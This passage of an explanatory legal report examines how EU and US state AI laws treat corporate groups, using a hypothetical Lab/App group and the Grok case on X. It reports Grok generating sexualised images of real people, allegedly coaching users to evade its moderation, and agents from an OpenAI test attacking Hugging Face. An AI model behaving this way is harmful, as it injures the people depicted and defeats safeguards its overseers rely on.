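Since July 2026, the AI Act's rules on which regulator is in charge have covered corporate groups. Previously, the AI Office had special responsibility for an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider had developed both. A group with its model in one company and its chatbot in another could fall outside that rule. The European Union extended the rule to providers "forming part of the same undertaking", with exceptions for areas such as product safety law, critical infrastructure and some uses by the police and banks.

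The Act's legislators disagreed about how to describe a group. The European Parliament's version referred to a "group of undertakings", according to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several legal entities. If the word means the same here, "same undertaking" should cover a parent and the subsidiaries it fully controls, though a joint venture would be harder to classify.

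The AI Office would therefore supervise Lab's model and App's chatbot. It would also supervise Europe's use of the chatbot, because Europe belongs to the same undertaking. The hospital in Lyon is outside the undertaking, so French authorities would generally supervise its use of the chatbot.

The amendment refers to "providers", in the plural, that form part of one undertaking, so two companies can share a parent and a regulator and still be separate providers with separate duties. This wording is probably the best evidence in the Act against assuming that one signature covers a whole group. The legislators would have had no reason to extend the rule if they had meant a group to count as one provider.

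### What the lists of signatories show

The Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code has 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Most are brand names, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that don't identify which company in the group signed. The list also doesn't show that OpenAI has made its Irish company responsible for complying with the code.

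Meta is not on the list. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The list has also changed without explanation. An earlier copy from the European Commission had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, later disappeared, and AI Studio Delta joined. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided they weren't eligible. They may also have asked not to appear, since the Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be listed. A customer who relies on a company's signature should keep a dated copy of the list.

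The transparency code's list is longer. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266 signatories after removing duplicates. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, so 56 had signed both. Meta, Google and Microsoft all signed Section 1, so Meta's objection to the general-purpose code evidently didn't extend to every EU code.

Seven agencies called McCann signed Section 2 separately, in Belgrade, Ljubljana, Podgorica, Sarajevo, Skopje, Tirana and Zagreb. Seven called Universal Media also signed separately, in the same cities but with Sofia instead of Tirana. PIA Media GmbH and PIA Media MUC GmbH also have separate entries. Dentsu, another international advertising group, appears only once.

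The separate entries prove that the Commission accepts signatures from individual companies with a shared name, but not that it requires each company to sign separately. An advertising network can include independently owned agencies that use its name by agreement, so there may be no parent with the authority to sign for all of them. Perhaps only some of the network's agencies wanted to sign. Agencies also have a good legal reason to sign individually, since the duties in Section 2 fall on the company that uses the AI, and each agency presumably makes its own advertisements.

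Google, Meta and Microsoft each have a single entry on the list. They signed as providers, and a group may well have only one company that places a given system on the market, so each entry could refer to that company. It could also refer to a parent signing for the whole group, or be a brand name entered without specifying a company. The list doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Some entries are much more precise. "Margelis.ai (Rūpestėlis Holding UAB)" gives both the brand and the company behind it. "Deutsche Lufthansa AG" is the exact name of an airline group's parent company. The group also includes Austrian Airlines, which is not on the list, so the safest reading is that Austrian Airlines has not signed. The "Google" entry doesn't support the same inference about affiliates because it names no particular company. Bulgari S.p.A. is on the list but its owner, the luxury group LVMH,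 is not, so a subsidiary can sign without its parent.

The way companies are listed also distorts the number of signatories. The seven McCann agencies count as seven and Google counts as one, although Google's systems produce far more AI-generated content. The total of 266 is therefore a poor measure of how much of that content the code covers.

### How the example group should sign

Suppose Lab and App are both outside the EU and Lab's model poses systemic risk. App builds the model into a chatbot under its own name, and Europe handles the contracts with EU customers. Lab's licence to App doesn't exclude the EU.

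Lab provides the model, so it should sign all three chapters of the general-purpose code. It also has to appoint a representative, and Europe is the obvious choice. App's signature would do little for Lab, because App doesn't provide a model and could sign only as a potential future provider. Parent's signature would help if the form made clear that Parent was signing for Lab and had authority to do so. Otherwise Parent would be promising to carry out another company's duties.

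App should sign Section 1 of the transparency code, whose commitments apply to the systems a signatory places on the market or puts into service. App may use a watermark Lab has built into the model, but Bontcheva and colleagues leave App responsible for making sure the chatbot's output is properly marked. Lab can also sign Section 1, as a model provider, to help App and other customers comply, but its signature wouldn't replace App's.

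Europe needs Section 2 only if it has disclosure duties as a deployer. If it advertised the chatbot with a realistic AI-generated video of a doctor, it would have to disclose that the video was a deepfake, and signing Section 2 would give it a recognised way to show compliance. The same would apply to the hospital if it published such a video itself, and no signature from the example group would cover the hospital.

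Parent could instead arrange for Europe to be the model's provider, much as OpenAI has done with its Irish company. Europe would then sign the general-purpose code, and EU regulators would have easy access to the provider. But Europe would be promising to assess and reduce risks in Lab's model, so it would need contractual rights to see Lab's test results and to stop sales in the EU.

The choice of provider may also affect the largest possible fine. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €15 million if Lab is the provider, because 3 percent of its revenue is only $1.2 million, and $90 million if Parent is. The guidelines don't specify whether a parent's turnover counts when its affiliate is the provider, so Lab's directors should not assume that the €15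 million limit applies.

The hospital in Lyon would benefit most from finding Lab's full legal name on the list for the general-purpose code and App's full legal name under Section 1 of the transparency code. If the lists gave only the group's brand, the hospital would have to ask Europe which company had signed.

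## How do American state laws treat affiliates when they make a safety framework compulsory?

California, New York and Illinois all count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether an AI developer is large enough to need a safety framework, but only the developer has to publish and follow one. A parent company's revenue can therefore bring its laboratory under these laws without requiring the parent to publish or follow a framework itself.

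### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislation tracker GovBuddy provides the full text in *SB 53* (2025). In its opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. The legislature made the frameworks compulsory because some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

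Three definitions determine who has to comply:

- "Affiliate" has much the same definition as in the US securities rules, so it covers a developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies.
- A frontier developer is a person (which can be a company) that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

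SB 53 uses the word "affiliate" only for this revenue calculation. The main duty falls on the large frontier developer, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, internal governance and the risks of internal use. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when they deploy a new model.

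The requirement to "comply with" the framework is the biggest change from the voluntary system, because a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. The developer still decides how strict the framework is, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

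### Parent's revenue and Lab's duty

In the EU example, Lab's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so SB 53 would not apply to Lab. Suppose instead that it took 2 × 10^26, which makes Lab a frontier developer.

Lab is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework because its affiliates' revenue is added to its own. Lab's revenue is only $40 million, but Parent is an affiliate because it controls Lab, and its $3 billion takes the total far above the $500 million threshold. App's and Europe's revenue also counts but doesn't change the result. The other three companies don't have to publish a framework because none of them has trained a frontier model.

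Parent may still make the important decisions. If Parent's board ordered a release that violated the framework, California could seek a penalty from Lab, but SB 53 contains no separate penalty for Parent.

Parent might prefer to publish one framework under the group's brand. But SB 53 requires the developer to publish a framework on "its" website and apply it to its own models, so a document that never mentions Lab might not be enough. Lab could avoid the problem by adopting the group's framework by name, much as OpenAI identifies OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible under California's law.

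Summaries of these laws could also mislead Lab's directors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes large frontier developers as those with revenue above $500 million, without mentioning affiliates, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* does the same for New York. Under either description, Lab would seem exempt. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* is more precise, referring to "group revenue" and advising developers to keep a record of what their affiliates earn.

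SB 53 doesn't settle whether payments between affiliates count toward its revenue threshold. A smaller group's product company might earn $480 million from customers and pay the group's laboratory $40 million for a licence. The two companies' gross revenues would then total $520 million, which is above the threshold, but excluding the licence payment would bring the total down to $480 million, which is below it.

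### False statements and penalties

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented its framework or complied with it. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

Under these rules, a false attestation by Lab can lead to a penalty. If Lab announced that it had run every test in its framework, knowing that it had skipped several, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if Lab fails to publish a framework or doesn't follow the one it has. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are subject to them. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate SB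 53 but face no penalty under this part of it.

The legislature softened the bill before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. One violation could now cost Lab 2.5 percent of its annual revenue, a sum equal to about 0.03 percent of Parent's. The law covers Lab because of Parent's size, so it is odd that the penalty does not take that size into account.

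A more serious gap is in how the law covers Parent's own statements. Suppose its chief executive falsely tells investors that "the group" follows the framework in full. Parent isn't a frontier developer, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to it. The state could argue that the chief executive was speaking for Lab, especially if Lab had approved the statement, but SB 53 has no rule on when a parent speaks for its subsidiary.

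Other Californian laws can apply to companies further up a group. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI after AI agents from one of its tests attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and include an allegation of misleading statements about safety. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but not OpenAI OpCo LLC, although the state can add defendants later. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims, but the suit shows that naming one company in a framework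 doesn't stop the state from suing others in the group.

### Split training, minority investors and deployers

Suppose a group divides the training of a model between two companies. Lab uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train the model, and App uses another 6 × 10^25 to improve it. SB 53 counts later training towards the total, so the result is a frontier model, with a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, and neither company meets this test. On this reading, no company in the group needs a framework. Parent's revenue is irrelevant because there is no frontier developer whose revenue it could be added to.

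California could reply that App's total should include the computing power Lab had already used. But then any outside firm that slightly adjusted someone else's frontier model would also be a frontier developer, which the legislature seems unlikely to have wanted. A better argument is that Parent ordered both stages and so used the computing power through its subsidiaries. SB 53 doesn't define "person", so it is hard to predict whether a court would accept this argument.

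New York and Illinois handle split training better. Both states define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so Lab and App could together count as one developer. It is less clear which of them would have to publish the framework or pay a penalty. Parent might also be part of the "person" if it had directed the work.

Under SB 53, a minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and the law doesn't define control. Suppose a software company with revenue of $50 billion buys 30 percent of an independent start-up that earns $40 million and trains a frontier model. Without special rights, that stake probably wouldn't amount to control. The answer would be less clear if the investor could also veto the budget or appoint half the board. The definition of control in US securities law might cover such rights, but a court wouldn't have to apply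 it to SB 53.

The start-up could also raise billions of dollars from investors without approaching the threshold, because investment isn't revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. A start-up with billions to spend is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, so closing this gap would be sensible. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the law.

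If App only deploys Lab's model, it has no duty to follow Lab's framework, however much it earns. But if Lab's framework promises to monitor chatbot users for signs of weapons research and App switches the monitoring off, Lab might have broken its own framework. To prevent this, Lab needs either a contract that lets it insist on the monitoring or Parent's help.

It is also unclear when Lab "deploys" the model, which is when its public report is due. SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a "third party", without specifying whether an affiliate is one. If App is a third party, Lab generally has to publish the report by the time App can use the model. Otherwise App's use may be internal, and Lab would only have to include any assessment of the catastrophic risks of that use in the confidential summaries it sends the state, normally every three months. The definition of affiliate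 treats each company as a separate person, which slightly favours counting App as a third party.

### Ownership disclosure in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by how much they spent on computing. A 2026 amendment replaced this with a revenue test like California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines affiliates as SB 53 does and uses the same $500 million threshold. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the same definition and threshold and also requires annual outside audits (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

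| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts affiliates' revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must publish and follow a framework | The large frontier developer, since January 2026 | The large frontier developer, from January 2027 | The large frontier developer, from January 2028 |
| Can treat companies acting in concert as one person | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership statement | None | At least every two years, from January 2027 | At least every year, from January 2027 |
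| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York and Illinois go beyond California by requiring large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the developer's identity, every name it does business under, its main address and its contacts for regulators. Illinois requires almost the same information.

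The list of owners depends on whether the group is publicly traded. If Lab or its ultimate parent is privately held, Lab must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of Lab, and anyone who did in the previous five years. If Parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of at least 50 percent. An investor with 30 percent of Lab would appear only in the first case.

In the example group, Lab files the statement and lists Parent as its owner. The rules don't require Lab to list App or Europe, which own no part of it, even though their revenue counts towards the threshold. A regulator could see from the statement who controls Lab but would have to ask which other companies Parent controls.

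App might still be fined if Lab fails to file. Both states allow a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. Neither law defines that term, but the wording could cover App. App would be wise to ask Lab for proof that it has filed.

The most useful part of the disclosure may be that it connects a brand to a legal entity, which Google, Meta and Anthropic do not do in their frameworks. New York has opened its registration portal and must publish a list of the developers that file. The law doesn't expressly require the state to publish their owners or trading names, but even a list of legal names would improve on most of the frameworks.

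### Regulating the company instead of the model

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since the main developers operate in all of them. Congress could still replace that standard, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. In writing any federal law, Congress would have to decide whether to regulate particular models or the companies that make them.

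Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating AI companies rather than individual models. They think training compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Compute is also hard to count, since a law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs or the generation of training data. And some dangers, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee, don't come from a particular model. They compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise largely as institutions because their products and risks change quickly.

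There is a reasonable case for keeping compute thresholds. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that compute is fairly easy to define and verify, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. Compute also correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links these advantages to a period when larger training runs were the main source of progress.

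The state laws combine the two approaches. A model's compute determines who is a frontier developer, but the framework must also cover the company's security and governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. They would go further and cover any entity that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Their rule would cover a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $2 billion research budget, although none of the three states would require it to have a framework.

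Their treatment of corporate groups is less developed. They would regulate corporate entities "or, in some cases, closely related groups of entities", but their sample wording applies to "an individual or entity" and doesn't add affiliates' spending together. Read literally, it would cover neither Lab nor Parent if each spent $600 million on the same research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that companies might divide their spending to stay below the threshold. They say American law already has ways to address this, including the common control tests in banking and veil piercing, in which a court disregards the separation between a company and its owners. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

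This is a good answer to deliberate evasion, but many groups divide their spending for ordinary reasons, such as tax or past acquisitions, and courts rarely pierce the veil without wrongdoing. Counting affiliates' spending from the start, as SB 53 does with revenue, would be simpler. The law would still have to specify which company has the duties. If they fell on the whole group, App's decision to switch off the monitoring would be the group's own failure, whatever Lab's contract allowed.

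Lawfare has published a proposal for an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer as a member. The proposal would also regulate companies instead of models and need a rule on whether Lab, Parent or both had to join.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their approach would cover too few companies. If dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, a spending threshold would miss small developers whose models could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need special regulation. A revenue threshold has the same weakness. An independent laboratory with Lab's model and Lab's $40 million in revenue wouldn't need a framework in any of the three states.

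## Who is responsible when one company in a group builds a model and another deploys it?

The company that builds a model and the company that deploys it are each usually responsible for what they control, even when they have the same parent. A safety framework that binds only the builder can miss dangers that the other company creates. The fullest example so far is the Grok chatbot, which produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X in early 2026. European and British regulators investigated X, a British lawmaker sued Grok's developer, and several governments in the United States sued companies across the group.

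### Safeguards in the model and in the product

Suppose Lab finishes a new model, and it passes every test in Lab's framework. Lab supplies the model to App, which connects it to tools that search scientific papers and run code. App also writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt instructs the model to assume that its users are qualified scientists. App releases the chatbot without telling Lab about either change.

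Some safeguards are part of the model, because the lab can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can leave hazardous material out of the training data. These safeguards remain when another company deploys the model, although a determined user may find wording that gets past a refusal. Other safeguards are part of the product around the model, such as the system prompt, filters that check requests and answers, limits on tools, age checks, and staff who close abusive accounts. A company that builds a new product has to set these up again.

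Changing the product can matter a great deal. Suppose Lab's model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a filter in Lab's test set-up blocks 90% of the remaining dangerous answers. On average, one dangerous answer gets through for every 200 dangerous requests. If App deploys the same model without the filter, ten get through. App's system prompt could also make the model refuse less often, and its tools could make each dangerous answer more useful.

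If Lab's framework binds only Lab, it may require new tests only when Lab trains or modifies a model. App has done neither, so Lab could honestly attest that it ran every required test. Even if the framework required a new evaluation after a change like App's, Lab would need to know about the change to run it.

Lab can reduce the problem by hosting the model itself. If App's chatbot sends every request to Lab's computers, Lab can keep its own filter running and watch for unusual use. If Lab instead gives App a copy of the model's weights, App can remove the filter and even retrain the model to refuse less. Lab should also test the model with the filter off and powerful tools attached, because someone will eventually build such a product.

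An unrelated customer would probably have a contract with Lab that prohibits certain uses and lets Lab cut off access. Companies in one group have less reason to write such a contract, and Lab can hardly cut off App if Parent objects. But Parent can order App to restore the filter the same day, without having to prove a breach of contract. Common ownership therefore makes the problem easier to fix once someone notices it, but it may also make it less likely that anyone has a duty to look for it.

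### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer.

| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Lab | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents |
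| Provider of the system | App | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and mark its output. For high-risk uses, also manage risks, test the system and design it for human oversight |
| Deployer | The hospital in Lyon | Disclose deepfakes. For high-risk uses, also follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system |

Common ownership doesn't change this division, since even the July 2026 rule on a single regulator treats a group's companies as separate providers. A company that does two of these jobs has both sets of duties.

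The Act requires more disclosure from Lab to App than from App to Lab. Lab must tell App enough about the model's capabilities and limits for App to meet its own obligations. App has no general duty to tell Lab that it has added tools or rewritten the system prompt. But if Lab's model poses systemic risk, Lab must assess risks from the model's use as well as its development, and it needs information that only App has to do that properly.

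A company can also change roles without meaning to. The Act treats systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk. If the hospital uses App's general chatbot for this purpose, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on much heavier duties once those rules apply. Neither Lab nor App would have tested the chatbot for that use.

The deployer's duties don't apply to people who use a chatbot for purely personal reasons. Many of the people who asked Grok for sexualised images were presumably in this position, which leaves the companies with the duties under the Act. The EU has since gone further and banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 and questions whether Europe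 needed a new rule or better enforcement of its existing ones.

### How Grok's images spread on X

Safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, and sexualised images of real people are a different kind of harm. The case is still useful because regulators and claimants have had to decide which company in a group to hold responsible for a model on another company's platform.

According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), x.AI Corp. owned both x.AI LLC, with which it developed and ran Grok, and X Corp., which ran the social network. The three companies correspond roughly to Parent, Lab and App, except that x.AI Corp. also worked on Grok, and the AI companies also offered Grok directly through their own app and website. SpaceX announced its purchase of the group in February 2026, after the worst of the episode. xAI's June safety framework binds only xAI LLC, not the company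 that runs X.

Grok became available on X in December 2024, at first for paying users. They could tag its account in a post and ask it to edit an image, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that image generation opened to all X users in December 2025. By early January, requests to undress people in photographs had become a trend.

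The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Baltimore also cites a *New York Times* estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over almost the same period. Neither figure is a full count, but both suggest that the number ran into the millions.

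News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Musk, who controls the group, said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement doesn't strictly contradict the estimate, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity. Nor does it address the complaint that Grok produced sexualised images of children.

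The way X deployed Grok made the harm worse without any change to the model. In a private chatbot, only the person who asked for an image sees it at first. On X, Grok's replies were public by default, so the person in the photograph, their friends and strangers could see the image.

On 8 January the companies restricted image generation on X to paying users. xAI then announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, in a statement quoted by Levy and Ortutay (2026). That account replies to posts on X, so the announced measures didn't cover the separate Grok app. Baltimore alleges that much the same functions remained available through Grok's app and website, and cites press reports from mid-January that found the same.

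The restrictions on X were a safeguard in one product and did not protect people whose pictures someone uploaded to the other product. Training the model itself to refuse such edits could have protected people in both products, though users would surely have looked for ways around that too. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even after the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented.

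The system prompt is also part of the dispute. Virginia alleges that the published prompt contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. Plaintiffs in a class action against xAI cite another published instruction, quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, that Grok had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless something outside the prompt's policy section specified some. Anyone can check what the published prompts contain, but the courts have not yet decided whether those prompts caused the images.

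In the example group, App writes the system prompt. The class action attributes Grok's system prompt to xAI, which also announced the new limits on X. As the model's maker, xAI seems to have controlled much of the product too, so a framework binding xAI LLC alone could have covered the model and the prompt. It is less clear which company decided to open image editing to every X user and publish the results. If X Corp. made those decisions, that framework would not have applied to them.

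### Why X faced the regulators and the whole group faced the lawsuits

| Who acted | Who they pursued | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, January 2026 | X | Duties of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator, January 2026 | X | Duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act |
| US attorneys general, January 2026 | xAI | A letter demanding changes |
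| City of Baltimore, March 2026 | X Corp., x.AI Corp., x.AI LLC and SpaceX | City consumer protection law |
| Jess Asato, a British lawmaker | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, formerly xAI | Privacy and data protection law |
| Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | Several companies, including SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence | State consumer protection laws |
| New Mexico, December 2026 | Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX | State consumer protection law and other claims |

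The European Commission and Ofcom are investigating X because the laws they are using apply to online platforms. The Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Under the AI Act, xAI would probably be the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and X at most a deployer with fairly light duties. The Digital Services Act instead makes X responsible. PPC Land reported that the Commission is also examining whether X carried out a special risk assessment before it introduced Grok functions with a critical effect on its risks. Adding such a function to the platform triggers that duty, whoever built it. If a similar duty applied to App, App would have had to examine its new tools and system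 prompt before releasing the chatbot, even though Lab had already tested the model.

X doesn't seem to have included Grok in its regular assessments. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none mentioned Grok. The earliest may have come before Grok joined X, but that can't explain the omission from all three. Vergnolle also studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that each of Grok's three variants was either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed all three.

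Responsibility would be simpler to assign if one company provided both X and Grok. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes Grok as developed by "the provider of X". If separate companies provide the network and the chatbot, as in Baltimore's account, X has more room to argue that Grok was someone else's product. Vergnolle's reading seems more sensible, since X's users encountered Grok on X, whichever company had built it. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms can't leave out integrated services as they choose. This is one scholar's conclusion from a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not yet reached a decision.

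Ofcom said in an October 2026 update that it had looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators responded. It had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom found against X, it would first issue a provisional finding, and X could reply.

Ofcom reported that the AI company had also stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the separate Grok service, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Ofcom's case was against X, but fixing the whole problem also required action by X's affiliate.

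American officials have separated the companies less carefully. The attorneys general addressed their letter to xAI, but it covered both businesses, as the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* shows. They asked how xAI would stop Grok producing the images and how it would let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. Giving users that control required authority over the platform. The demand was reasonable because x.AI Corp. owned X Corp. at the time, but the model company alone might have been unable to meet it.

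Consumer protection law makes it easier to sue several companies at once, because each may have made its own misleading statements. X Corp. promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation in its rules, and xAI prohibited pornographic depictions of real people in its acceptable use policy. Baltimore relies on both documents and alleges that Grok itself violated them. It also accuses the three companies below SpaceX in the corporate group of acting together to deploy and promote Grok.

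Baltimore's case against SpaceX is weaker. In its description of the defendants, the city gives each of the other companies a part in Grok, but for SpaceX it mentions only Musk's role as chief executive and the acquisition. SpaceX bought the group after the January surge, so the city may struggle to hold the company responsible for that period. Claims about later events could be easier to bring. The suit moved to federal court in May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*).

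Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue over Grok. New Mexico followed on 1 December, and MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports that the state sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, lists more defendants, separating X.AI Corp. from SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and adding X Payments LLC. Other reports mention only some of these defendants, and one mentions only Musk and xAI, so a reader who relied on a headline could easily misunderstand which companies the state had sued.

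New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk about the images and that managers dismissed or ignored them. If proven, this would help explain why the state sued Musk as well as his companies. The state also alleges that the companies trained Grok on photographs people had posted on X, without telling them or asking permission. If so, X supplied training data for the model as well as an audience for its output. Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) notes that a judge has yet to assess the claims.

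### The company's defence

Asato's case has produced the most detailed public defence. Asato is suing the AI company in London over sexualised images that users made with Grok, arguing that the way the company designed and trained the model made the images possible. The claim is against the model's builder, which may be why X is not the defendant. In a written defence dated 29 October, the company replied that it had removed the images that broke its terms. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports its argument that the remaining images could not breach Asato's privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. On data protection, the company argues in part that it did not determine what users asked for.

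Asato replies that the company "wants to have it both ways". Asato says the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls. If that is right, distinguishing the builder from the deployer hardly helps the company, because it both built and deployed the model, while X provided the platform where people saw the images.

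The companies have mostly blamed users. X's safety team posted that people who made this material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). The AI company said it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its tools. SpaceX is also suing at least two people in the United States it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

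This argument has some merit, since a person who spends hours defeating a filter is clearly to blame for the result. It is weaker for someone who typed a few words under a stranger's photograph. Virginia also alleges that its investigators found Grok advising users on how to avoid the words that trigger its moderation, which would mean the product helped people get around its own safeguards.

In these statements, neither the AI company nor X blames the other. If the two companies were unrelated, the model's maker might well have blamed the way the platform published the images, and the platform might well have blamed the model for producing them. Their contract might then have determined who paid. A common parent bears the cost whichever subsidiary loses, so it has little reason to encourage a public dispute. The public therefore learns less about which company made which decision.

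xAI has also tried to benefit from X's contracts. Four people are suing it in California in a proposed class action over sexualised images, and three of them use X. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas because X's terms direct users to sue there. It argued that the three had accepted those terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use their accounts. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user, and nobody shared the images of her on X. The judge refused in September to transfer or pause the case, according to Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

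xAI had more success in Texas. In October a federal judge there refused to dismiss its suit against Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator whom it accuses of breaching its terms of service by suing over Grok images in New York, Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, reported. Both rulings were about where the parties may sue, and neither decided who was responsible for the images.

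A platform can write its terms to protect other companies in its group, so xAI, which makes Grok, was entitled to rely on X's terms in court. But it is awkward for X to leave Grok out of three risk reports while xAI relies on those terms.

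## What happens to a commitment when the company that made it is bought, merged or renamed?

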